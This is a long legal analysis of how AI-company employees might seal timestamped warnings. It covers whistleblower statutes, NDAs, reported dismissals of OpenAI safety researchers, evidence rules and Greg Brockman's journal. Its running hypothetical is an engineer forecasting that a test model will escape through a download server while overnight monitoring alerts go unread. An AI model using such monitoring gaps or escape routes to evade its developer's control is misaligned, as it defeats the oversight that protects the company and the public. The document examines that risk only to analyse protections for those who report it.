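Kathleen Niswander adjusted claims from home for the Cincinnati Insurance Company and had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them files on policyholders' claims, which had little to do with pay but which she thought would help her remember how the company had retaliated against her. The company fired her. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the firing after considering six factors:

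- how the employee obtained the documents
- who received them
- what they contained, including how confidential and how relevant they were
- why the employee handed them over, and whether a formal request in the lawsuit called for them
- what the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

Niswander had obtained the files honestly and shown them only to her lawyers, but she lost, mainly because the files were confidential and barely relevant. The last factor, whether the employee had an alternative to copying, matters most to the engineer, because a short note written from memory would make copying look unnecessary.

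Joyce Quinlan took far more documents and fared better in court. She was a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, a New Jersey manufacturer, and believed the company had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. She copied more than 1,800 pages and gave them to her lawyers. She later received the man's performance appraisal in the ordinary course of her work, and her lawyer used it to question a witness. The company then fired her. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court restored a jury's multimillion-dollar award. The trial judge had told the jury that the company could fire her for taking documents but not for her lawyer's use of the appraisal, and the Supreme Court let that distinction stand.

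The court's test resembles the one in *Niswander*, but the court also considers how much the disclosure disrupted the business and why the employee copied a document when she could have described it to her lawyer, who could then have requested it during the case. The engineer can likewise name an internal report in the note and leave the report where it is.

An employee who wins under this test can still be prosecuted. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the same court let a criminal case proceed against a school board clerk who had taken hundreds of confidential documents for her own lawsuit. She could argue in her defence that she had a right to take them, but *Quinlan* didn't give her immunity.

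The decision most relevant to Californian AI companies is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers the state. Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a defence contractor, of defrauding the government. Shortly before her job ended, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of files, including trade secrets and the company's communications with its lawyers. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse a whistleblower for taking documents. Even if it could, Cafasso would have had to show why she reasonably needed to take these particular documents, and she had copied files far too indiscriminately to show that.

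Later judges have used that opening. In 2017 a federal court in San Diego allowed Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank, to argue at trial that he had good reason to copy files, even though he had sent some of them to his mother for safekeeping. The court did not declare the copying lawful. The ruling gives some hope to an employee who keeps a few clearly relevant pages because the company might destroy them. The pages would need to show wrongdoing, though, and an employee recording a forecast seldom has pages that do.

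### OpenAI's exit agreements

The AI industry's best-known confidentiality dispute involved departing OpenAI employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had pressed them to accept non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. LawAI notes that the terms would have barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, even on the basis of public facts. A former employee could therefore have broken the agreement by opening a sealed note that criticised the company, even if the note contained no secrets.

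OpenAI quickly apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would remove them from future contracts. Lawyers for current and former employees also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the company's NDAs broke securities rules because they did not exempt reports to the agency.

OpenAI changed its paperwork, but the law still allowed the old terms. Bullock and Arnold observe that any other AI company could propose similar ones. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would close part of this gap by preventing employees from waiving its protections by contract. The bill covers only reports to the government or inside the company, so a note held by a journalist or watchdog group would still be subject to the NDA.

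Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo criticising its security. By his account, as told in the 2024 blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, the main official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document he shared with outside researchers. He has said he removed sensitive material before sharing it. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. If that is accurate, a company can object to a sentence about its general expectations, so it could also object to the engineer's forecast, which is at least as specific.

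### The dismissals of autumn 2026

When the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the company said little more than that they had mishandled sensitive information. It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI told staff in an internal memo that it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written.

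More specific allegations emerged later in October. OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

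The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each described a different conversation about the reasons:

- Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, says OpenAI complained about communications with METR but gave no examples and put nothing in writing.
- Wang says the stated reason was opening an executive's email. OpenAI had granted access to that inbox for recruiting, and Wang says that IT never acted on a later request to remove it.
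- Balesni says OpenAI complained of too much talking to outside safety organisations and implied a leak of company intellectual property.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) adds that Wang reported opening the email within minutes. It also quotes the researchers' statement that they never dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and clearly side with the three researchers.

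These accounts don't fully contradict each other, because someone can discuss safety with outsiders as part of the job and still tell them something the company considers secret. The public can't tell whether that happened without knowing what the three shared. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what they had shared and why sharing it was a fireable offence, and requested answers by 13 November.

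Balesni lost the job even though the researchers' letter, as Chan reported, says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Most US employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The engineer could therefore still be dismissed over a sealed record that breaks no agreement, unless a statute against retaliation applies.

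Records might have helped the three afterwards, because neither side can easily prove what was in messages that have disappeared. If Balesni had hashed and timestamped each redacted document before sending it, a court could later have confirmed which version was sent. But keeping copies of the documents could have raised the retention problem, and an investigator who found encrypted files on a personal phone might have become more suspicious. The safest place for such copies is the company's own system, with only the hashes kept outside it.

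### Drafting the engineer's note

The engineer's first draft might name the test environment, explain that a model can escape through the server it uses to download software, and quote a private message in which a colleague admits that nobody reads the alerts at night. This would be excellent evidence, but the company could call the description of its internal system, the security flaw and the message confidential.

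A safer draft keeps the judgment and points to the details without including them:

> 2 March. I am [name], a safety engineer at [company]. This is my own opinion. I think there is a 30% chance that, by 31 December this year, a model in internal testing will reach a computer system outside the company without permission. An outsider who follows the news would probably say 10%. My estimate is higher because of weaknesses I have seen at work, which I am leaving out on purpose. I described them in an internal report I filed on 27 February. If the company fixes them, my estimate falls to 5%.

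Even this version reveals non-public information, namely that the engineer has seen weaknesses and that an internal report exists. The engineer could cut both sentences, but the forecast would then look like a guess. While only the hash is public, nobody else can read the sentences, and the engineer can ask a lawyer about them before revealing the note.

Leaving out the details makes the forecast less impressive if it comes true. An outsider might have given a 10% chance to a breach from anywhere in the company but only 1% to a breach from this environment through this server. If the September incident matches the first draft, the engineer gave it 30 times the probability that the outsider did. With the safer draft, the ratio is only three, which makes a lucky guess a much more plausible explanation.

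The safer draft also can't show that the engineer understood the cause. A model might get out in September through a different flaw, and the note would look just as accurate as if the engineer had identified the right one, so readers should give it less credit. The company could say that it fixed everything the engineer had in mind, and only the February report could show otherwise.

That report stays with the company, which could lose it or produce an edited version. To make edits detectable, the engineer can hash the report with a nonce on the work computer and add the hash to the note. If the company later has to produce the report in a lawsuit, anyone with the nonce can check the original file against the hash, but not a PDF made from it. A security team may see hashing a confidential file as the first step of a leak, so the engineer should use only tools that the company permits.

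## Whether whistleblower law protects someone who seals a warning

Whistleblower statutes limit a company's freedom to fire people, but they protect only people who give certain kinds of information to certain recipients. When the note is sealed in March, it has no recipient.

### Why a report needs a recipient

Paul Somers, an executive at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him soon afterwards, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the Securities and Exchange Commission information about a securities violation, and Somers had told only his employer. An engineer who seals a warning without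 telling anyone has an even weaker claim under the act.

The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but only those made to people on a fixed list. Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, for telling a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's auditing. They argued that the act protected them because it covers employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, and a newspaper story might do that. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected this argument in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). An engineer could make a similar argument about a time-locked note that a regulator might read after it unlocks, but would probably lose too.

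A retaliation claim also requires a link between the report and the punishment. A company that doesn't know about a sealed note can't have fired an engineer for writing it, so the engineer has no retaliation claim based on the note.

The case is harder if the IT department discovers an encrypted file in April, and a manager guesses that it is a complaint to a regulator and fires the engineer. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, also forbids retaliation by an employer who believes that an employee "may disclose" information to an agency. New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers employees who threaten to disclose. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, protects lawful steps taken "in furtherance of" a lawsuit under it, which can include collecting facts before filing. One of these rules might protect an engineer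 who was preparing a report, but an engineer who sealed the note solely to be proved right in October would struggle to qualify under any of them.

The laws most likely to matter to an AI company's staff differ in who can receive a report and what it must concern.

| Law | Protected recipients | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank | The SEC | A possible securities violation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, internal investigators | Certain frauds, or a breach of SEC rules |
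| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | A violation of any law or regulation |
| California SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, certain colleagues who can investigate | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |
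| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, internal investigators | A violation of federal law, a danger the company fails to address, or a security lapse |

Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to listed companies. It may protect their AI staff if a disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The engineer's forecast involves none of these unless the company has misled investors about its testing.

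### The two California statutes

LawAI calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It covers ordinary employees whatever their job, and they need only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a law or regulation. It doesn't cover a forecast that involves no suspected violation.

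SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer who works on test environments probably qualifies, but a product engineer who notices the same log entry probably doesn't. LawAI had praised an earlier draft for also covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, whom the final definition leaves out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

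A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also come about in one of a few listed ways. The engineer's scenario meets this requirement because the list includes a model evading its developer's control, but the risk may be too small to count as material. If one escape in a thousand led to a disaster that large, a 30% chance of an escape would mean a 0.03% chance of the disaster, and nobody knows whether a court would consider that material.

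The engineer has an easier route, because SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the law's own requirements, even if they don't involve a catastrophic risk. The law requires a large developer to follow a safety framework, which must cover risks from models used inside the company. Suppose the framework promises constant monitoring of tests, and the engineer knows that nobody reads the alerts at night. Reporting that broken promise is much safer than reporting a forecast. Since SB 53 is state law, the product engineer could report the violation too, under section 1102.5.

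Large developers must run an internal channel where covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and it generally must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer who uses the channel therefore gets a series of dated replies, which may later be more useful than a sealed note because they show what the company knew.

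### Reports of future breaches in Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur", including reasonable suspicions of such breaches. A 30% forecast hardly meets that standard. But the AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and keep the models secure. An engineer in Paris could therefore report that the test environment is inadequate now and give the 30% forecast as a reason.

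The directive also lets someone who has reported to an authority go public if it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The engineer could report on 2 March and plan to open a sealed copy in September if the authority has done nothing by then. Reporting only inside the company doesn't start this period. An employee can skip the wait in some situations, such as an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Because member states apply the directive through their own laws, the engineer would need to check French law first.

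British law can protect a worker at Google DeepMind in London who reports that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", even if no law has been broken. In *Kraus v Penna*, an employment appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same list of wrongs to mean more probable than not, so a warning that gives a 30% chance of harm might not qualify. The worker's lawyer could argue that a 30% chance of serious harm is already a danger.

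### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. A worker who won a retaliation case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill would not protect a note left with a custodian such as Psst, because Psst isn't on its list of recipients.

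The Senate sent the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since. According to Tech Policy Press, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Congress has to pass that bill in some form. On 24 June the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators had filed it but not yet taken it up (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress still hadn't passed the defence bill on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026) urged it to do so in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. The amendment may not survive, so employees can't count on its protections when deciding whether to seal or disclose a concern.

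A third proposal is part of the Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging House of Representatives draft from June 2026. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes its whistleblower section as protecting people who report a violation of federal AI law. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) also covers disclosures described in the statute for federal employees, which include dangers to public health or safety. Courts would have to decide how well a rule written for civil servants fits an engineer at a private company.

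But for three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could include parts of SB 53. Section 1102.5 would still apply because the draft exempts laws of general application. In July, some of the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

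### What makes a danger substantial and specific

For a forecaster, the most important part of the Senate bill is its protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would not have to identify a broken law. Federal employees have had a similar protection for decades. Illinois and New York extend it to private employees, so a colleague in New York already has a right that the engineer in California mostly lacks.

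In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court explained how to judge whether a warning discloses a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had lost her job after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The court said the judgment depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. A harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" doesn't count. Two years later the same court held that some of Chambers's statements were protected disclosures.

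By this test, the engineer's forecast does well on likelihood and timing, since it gives a 30% chance and a deadline ten months away. It does badly on consequences, because "reach a computer system outside the company" could mean a harmless request to a public website or an attack on a hospital. The safer draft of the note is also hardly specific, since it leaves out the weaknesses.

The details that make a private note risky also make a report eligible for legal protection, so the engineer should write two documents. The sealed note should contain little more than the forecast. The report to a manager or regulator should name the test environment, explain the weakness and describe who could get hurt.

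The Senate bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not the danger itself. Read literally, it might not protect the first person to report a danger, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. A court might well read it more generously, but Congress could easily fix the wording. The bill's separate rule on security is broader, since it covers any lapse that "could potentially" let someone steal an advanced AI system. An engineer reporting a weakness that could let a model escape therefore has reason to say if a thief could use it too.

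Under most of these laws, the employee needs only a reasonable belief at the time of the report. A forecast that gave an incident a 30% chance within the year doesn't become unreasonable if the year passes without one. A sealed note could help show that the employee held the belief before receiving a bad performance review. The company's motive is a separate question. Tech Policy Press describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Even a perfect record of her objections wouldn't settle that dispute.

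### Lawsuits that start in secret

American law already lets people file a dated allegation and keep it from the accused. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for cheating the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The person files the complaint under court seal, without telling the company, and gives the government a copy along with nearly all the important evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, but judges can extend it for good cause, and it often lasts for years while the government investigates.

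The filing date matters because, under the first-to-file rule, no other private person can bring a related suit based on the same facts while the first suit is pending. Someone who sealed a private note two years before the first suit gets no priority from it, even if the timestamp is reliable.

An early leak doesn't necessarily ruin the case. Cori and Kerri Rigsby, who handled insurance claims after Hurricane Katrina, accused State Farm of passing off wind damage as flood damage so that a federal programme would pay. While the suit was under seal, their lawyer sent a filing from it to journalists at several news organisations. State Farm argued that the courts had to dismiss the suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *State Farm v. Rigsby* (2016). It reasoned that the seal existed mainly to protect the government's investigation, so it made little sense to punish a breach by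 dismissing a case that could recover the government's money. Judges can still dismiss a suit if the breach is serious, but they can also fine the person responsible or discipline the lawyer.

Unlike a sealed note, the complaint goes to the government right away, and the government can act on it. The secrecy is also temporary and isn't meant to protect the whistleblower. Once a judge lifts the seal, the company usually learns who sued.

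### Borrowing the date of an earlier report

The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful case, and it normally pays only for information it didn't already have. This gives an employee a reason to skip the company's compliance department, in case a colleague reaches the SEC first. The 120-day rule weakens this incentive. If an employee reports internally and sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats it as having arrived on the date of the internal report.

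If the engineer's internal report of 27 February described a securities violation, the engineer would have 120 days, until 27 June, to go to the SEC and keep the February date. Sealing a note without reporting it doesn't start the 120 days. The engineer would have to prove the February date to the SEC's satisfaction, and a timestamped hash of the report would be good evidence that the text existed by then, but not that anybody received it.

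The rule helps only with awards. Somers could not have used it to gain Dodd-Frank's protection for the period before he reported to the SEC. The awards have also shrunk, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The law firm also describes a different 120-day limit, within which a company that receives an internal complaint must report itself to the Justice Department to have the best chance of avoiding prosecution.

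### What a deposit office could copy

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended that California consider a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. They wanted to assure whistleblowers that somebody would use their information, and companies that their trade secrets wouldn't leak to rivals. Such an office could also store warnings and record their dates.

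The main design choice is whether the office's staff read a deposit when it arrives. If an engineer deposits an encrypted file and keeps the key, the office can't read it, and a court could reasonably find that the engineer hasn't provided any information. If the staff can read it, the deposit is a report to the government and could be protected under existing law, provided its subject qualifies. The better arrangement, similar to the one in the False Claims Act, is for the office to read the note when it arrives and keep it from the company and the public until later. The law should state that making a deposit counts as a protected disclosure, so that employees don't have to guess whether they are protected.

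The office would then have to act on what it reads. An agency that had held the engineer's warning since March and ignored it would share the blame for what happened in September. This is a good reason to require a reply within a fixed period, as the EU directive does, but it also gives agencies a reason to dislike the arrangement.

Other features of the False Claims Act would transfer well. The office could require depositors to include their main evidence, which would discourage vague predictions. The law could require the office to ask a judge for permission to keep a deposit closed beyond the agreed date. Following *Rigsby*, it would make sense to punish a leak without invalidating the leaked record. Congress would also need to exempt deposits from freedom-of-information requests, as the House draft does for reports from safety auditors.

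First-to-file priority would be a mistake for a deposit office. In a fraud case, a second person with the same story adds little, and the government doesn't want to pay twice. But a deposit office, like an escrow, would need matching reports. Excluding latecomers would discourage them, and a race to be first would produce many hasty notes. The office should record the order in which deposits arrive but not reward it.

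A version of the 120-day rule would be more useful. An employee could deposit a short warning on 2 March, get legal advice, and then file a full report that keeps the March date. But the 120 days would end on 30 June, well before the September incident. A longer period would give people more reason to wait while the test environment stayed unsafe. A limit close to the SEC's seems right for employees who have told only the office. Those who have already warned their company could reasonably have longer.

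### Deadlines that pass while a record stays closed

The time limit for a retaliation claim usually runs from the retaliation, whether or not any record is still sealed. Suppose the company fires the engineer on 15 June for making an internal report, and the sealed note opens on 31 December. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. That period ends on 12 December, while the note is still closed. Somers had missed this deadline, which is partly why he needed Dodd-Frank's longer one. Section 1102.5 generally allows three years to sue.

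Under the Senate bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The complaint follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days, and the bill doesn't set a different limit. If the 90 days apply, the engineer would have to complain by 13 September. Missing that date could rule out a lawsuit, even though the bill allows one up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years.

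A dated note can even shorten the time the engineer has to sue. If the engineer writes in March 2027 that a manager blocked a promotion because of an earlier safety report, the company can use the note to argue that the engineer knew the important facts by then. If that argument succeeded, the three-year rule would give the engineer until March 2030 to sue, even if proof turned up only in 2029.

Legal claims over the underlying wrongdoing also expire. A suit under the False Claims Act must usually be filed within six years of the fraud, and never more than ten years after it. A record locked for fifteen years could therefore reveal a fraud after the deadline to sue has passed.

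The engineer can avoid most of these problems by keeping a readable copy to show a lawyer. If a custodian holds the only copy, the agreement should require the custodian to return it whenever the depositor needs it for a legal claim, because a 90-day deadline leaves little time to argue about access.

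## How courts treat private notes written before a dispute

Suppose the company whose systems the model reached in September sues the AI company, and its lawyers want to show the jury the engineer's March note. A hash, a timestamp and an expert's certificate can provide most of what they need to authenticate it. The lawyers also need the judge's permission to use the note as proof of what it says, and cryptography helps much less with that.

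The obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine a document. In the first draft, the engineer wrote that nobody reads the alerts at night. If the lawyers offer the draft to prove that nobody read them, it is hearsay, however good the timestamp. They can more easily get it admitted if they offer it only to show that the engineer was worried in March, because the rules generally allow statements of what a person was thinking at the time. That could be enough in a retaliation case, where the engineer has to show a reasonable belief, but it wouldn't prove that the test environment was unsafe.

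Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a court can exclude a statement even when its date is reliable. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and sued in August 2024 over its turn to business. He wanted to use social media posts from 17 May 2024 at trial, in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the posts as hearsay, although they were public and dated and the order mentions no dispute over who wrote them.

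The same order excluded a Wall Street Journal article, along with testimony that only quoted it. But it allowed two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, to be questioned about an article they had written for The Economist. The order also excluded some of OpenAI's evidence, including the findings of a law firm's investigation into the company's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

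A judge may also question the basis of a forecast. Musk's expert on AI safety, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had cited other people's probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, without adopting them as his own. The judge let Russell testify about the risks of AI in general but excluded his opinion that they could become catastrophic, partly because it relied on those numbers. The engineer's 30% is the engineer's own figure, but a judge would still want to know where it came from, and the safer draft of the note leaves that out.

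### Four routes past the hearsay rule

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have largely copied, provide several ways to admit a statement despite the hearsay rule. Four matter most for a private note.

| Route | Who has to testify | What an early, provable date adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consistent statement | The author | A great deal, if the note predates any motive to lie |
| Recorded recollection | The author, who no longer remembers well enough | Some support for the claim that the memory was fresh |
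| Business record | A records custodian, unless a certificate will do | Little, because the routine matters more |
| Opponent's own statement | Not necessarily anyone | Proof that an employee wrote it before leaving |

The engineer would use a prior consistent statement if they testified to having expected a breach and the company's lawyer suggested that they had invented this afterwards. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists four requirements:

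- The author testifies and faces cross-examination.
- The other side has suggested, openly or by implication, that the testimony is a recent invention or the product of an improper influence or motive.
- The earlier statement agrees with the testimony.
- The author made the earlier statement before the supposed motive to lie arose.

The last requirement comes from the Supreme Court's *Tome v. United States* (1995). Prosecutors charged Matthew Tome with sexually abusing his young daughter. The defence suggested that she had made up the accusation so she could live with her mother. Prosecution witnesses repeated statements she had made to them after that supposed motive arose. An appeals court allowed this testimony after weighing her motive to lie against the value of her statements. The Supreme Court reversed, because if someone has a reason to lie, telling the same story several times does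 nothing to show that it is true. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *Prieto v. United States*, describes *Tome* as reading an older common-law rule into the modern one.

A timestamp from 2 March easily rebuts a claim that the engineer lied because of a motive that arose in September, so the company will look for an earlier motive. It might find a poor performance review in January, and the timestamp can't show that the engineer didn't resent it. The company could also argue that the engineer sealed the warning because they already expected a dispute. The engineer can reply that expecting to be disbelieved isn't a reason to lie. That reply would be more convincing from someone who had sealed notes routinely since their first month in the job than from someone who sealed one note after an argument.

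This route also depends on how the company challenges the engineer's testimony. If its lawyer accepts that the engineer was sincere in March and argues only that the engineer was wrong, the note has no accusation of invention to rebut. Since 2014, the rule has also let courts admit earlier statements that answer other attacks on a witness's credibility, such as a claim that the witness misremembers.

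The rule on recorded recollection applies when a witness once knew something but can no longer recall it fully. Trials often come years after the events, so an engineer could easily forget which alert went unread on which night. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh and must vouch for its accuracy. A timestamp helps by showing the longest the delay could have been. If the alert was on 26 February and the timestamp is from 2 March, the engineer wrote within four days. The lawyer may then read the note aloud, but the jury receives it as an exhibit only if the other side offers it. The rule covers only what the witness knew, so it excludes forecasts. The safer draft, which omits the weaknesses, would give the lawyer almost nothing to read.

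The business-records exception to the hearsay rule covers a record only if someone with knowledge made it near the time of the events, as a regular practice of an organisation's ordinary activity. A private warning fails this test even if its date is proven. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use a statement that a train driver had given after a crash and before his death. The Supreme Court refused to admit it because the railway's business was running trains and the statement was mainly useful for lawsuits. The engineer's internal report of 27 February is more likely to qualify if the safety team files such reports every week. A custodian's register could prove that a deposit arrived on 2 March, but the contents of the deposit would need a separate basis for admission under the hearsay rule.

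The fourth route is the most promising for the company that is suing. A party can use its opponent's own statements against it, and an employee's statement counts as the employer's if it concerns the employee's job and the employee made it while still working there. The note might count as the AI company's own statement, even though no manager ever read it. Unlike the first two routes, this one doesn't require the engineer to testify, or even to be alive. A timestamp would help by showing that the engineer wrote the note before leaving the company. A judge might still doubt that a forecast on a personal laptop was part of the job. Judges would probably be more wary if the engineer were suing, because employees could then write evidence for themselves and attribute it to their employer.

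English civil courts are less strict about hearsay. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they don't exclude evidence for being hearsay but decide how much weight to give it. Among other things, they consider whether the author wrote at the time of the events and had any motive to misrepresent them. For a Google DeepMind employee in London, an early date would count directly toward the weight of a note.

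### Greg Brockman's journal

The best-known private record by an AI insider is the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder and a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. He had typed it on his laptop since 2010. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages in discovery, and nobody outside the case knew the journal existed until January 2026, according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

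Under California fraud law, a promise counts as a misrepresentation if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, so Musk needed evidence of what OpenAI's founders privately intended in 2017. That September, Altman told Musk he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through one of Musk's employees. On 6 November, Brockman wrote in the journal that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they were running a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, he added, "then it was a lie".

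Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted these lines on 15 January 2026 in an order that sent most of the case to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw). She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in favour of the party that wants a trial, so this wasn't a finding that he had deceived anyone. The journal was still under court seal when she quoted it (the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World), so a seal may not keep an author's note private.

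The next day OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer extracts. After the line about the lie, the entry continues, "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", which can be read as Brockman working out what he could honestly tell Musk. OpenAI adds that Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever never accepted the terms on which Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. The longer version weakens the most damaging reading, but it also contains the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI's extracts have gaps too.

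When one side in a court case introduces part of a statement, the other side can insist on introducing any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider with it. Since December 2023, this rule has applied even if the other part would otherwise be hearsay. An engineer who uses a Merkle tree to reveal one paragraph out of eight can expect the company to invoke the rule to seek the other seven.

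In May, Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about the journal in front of the jury, using it to suggest greed as well as deceit. After Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, the lawyer Steven Molo asked about a 2017 entry that reads "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Brockman answered that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026). In another entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". According to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, the November entries followed a discussion between Brockman and Sutskever about removing Musk from the board.

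The jury did not decide who was right about the journal. On 18 May, after two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, and Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)).

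For the claims with a three-year limit, Musk had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the alleged wrong before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to his testimony that he had suspected a swindle in 2017, and to documents about the planned for-profit arm that Altman had sent him in 2018 and 2019. Those dated messages concerned what Musk knew, and the journal could not help him on that question because he had never seen it.

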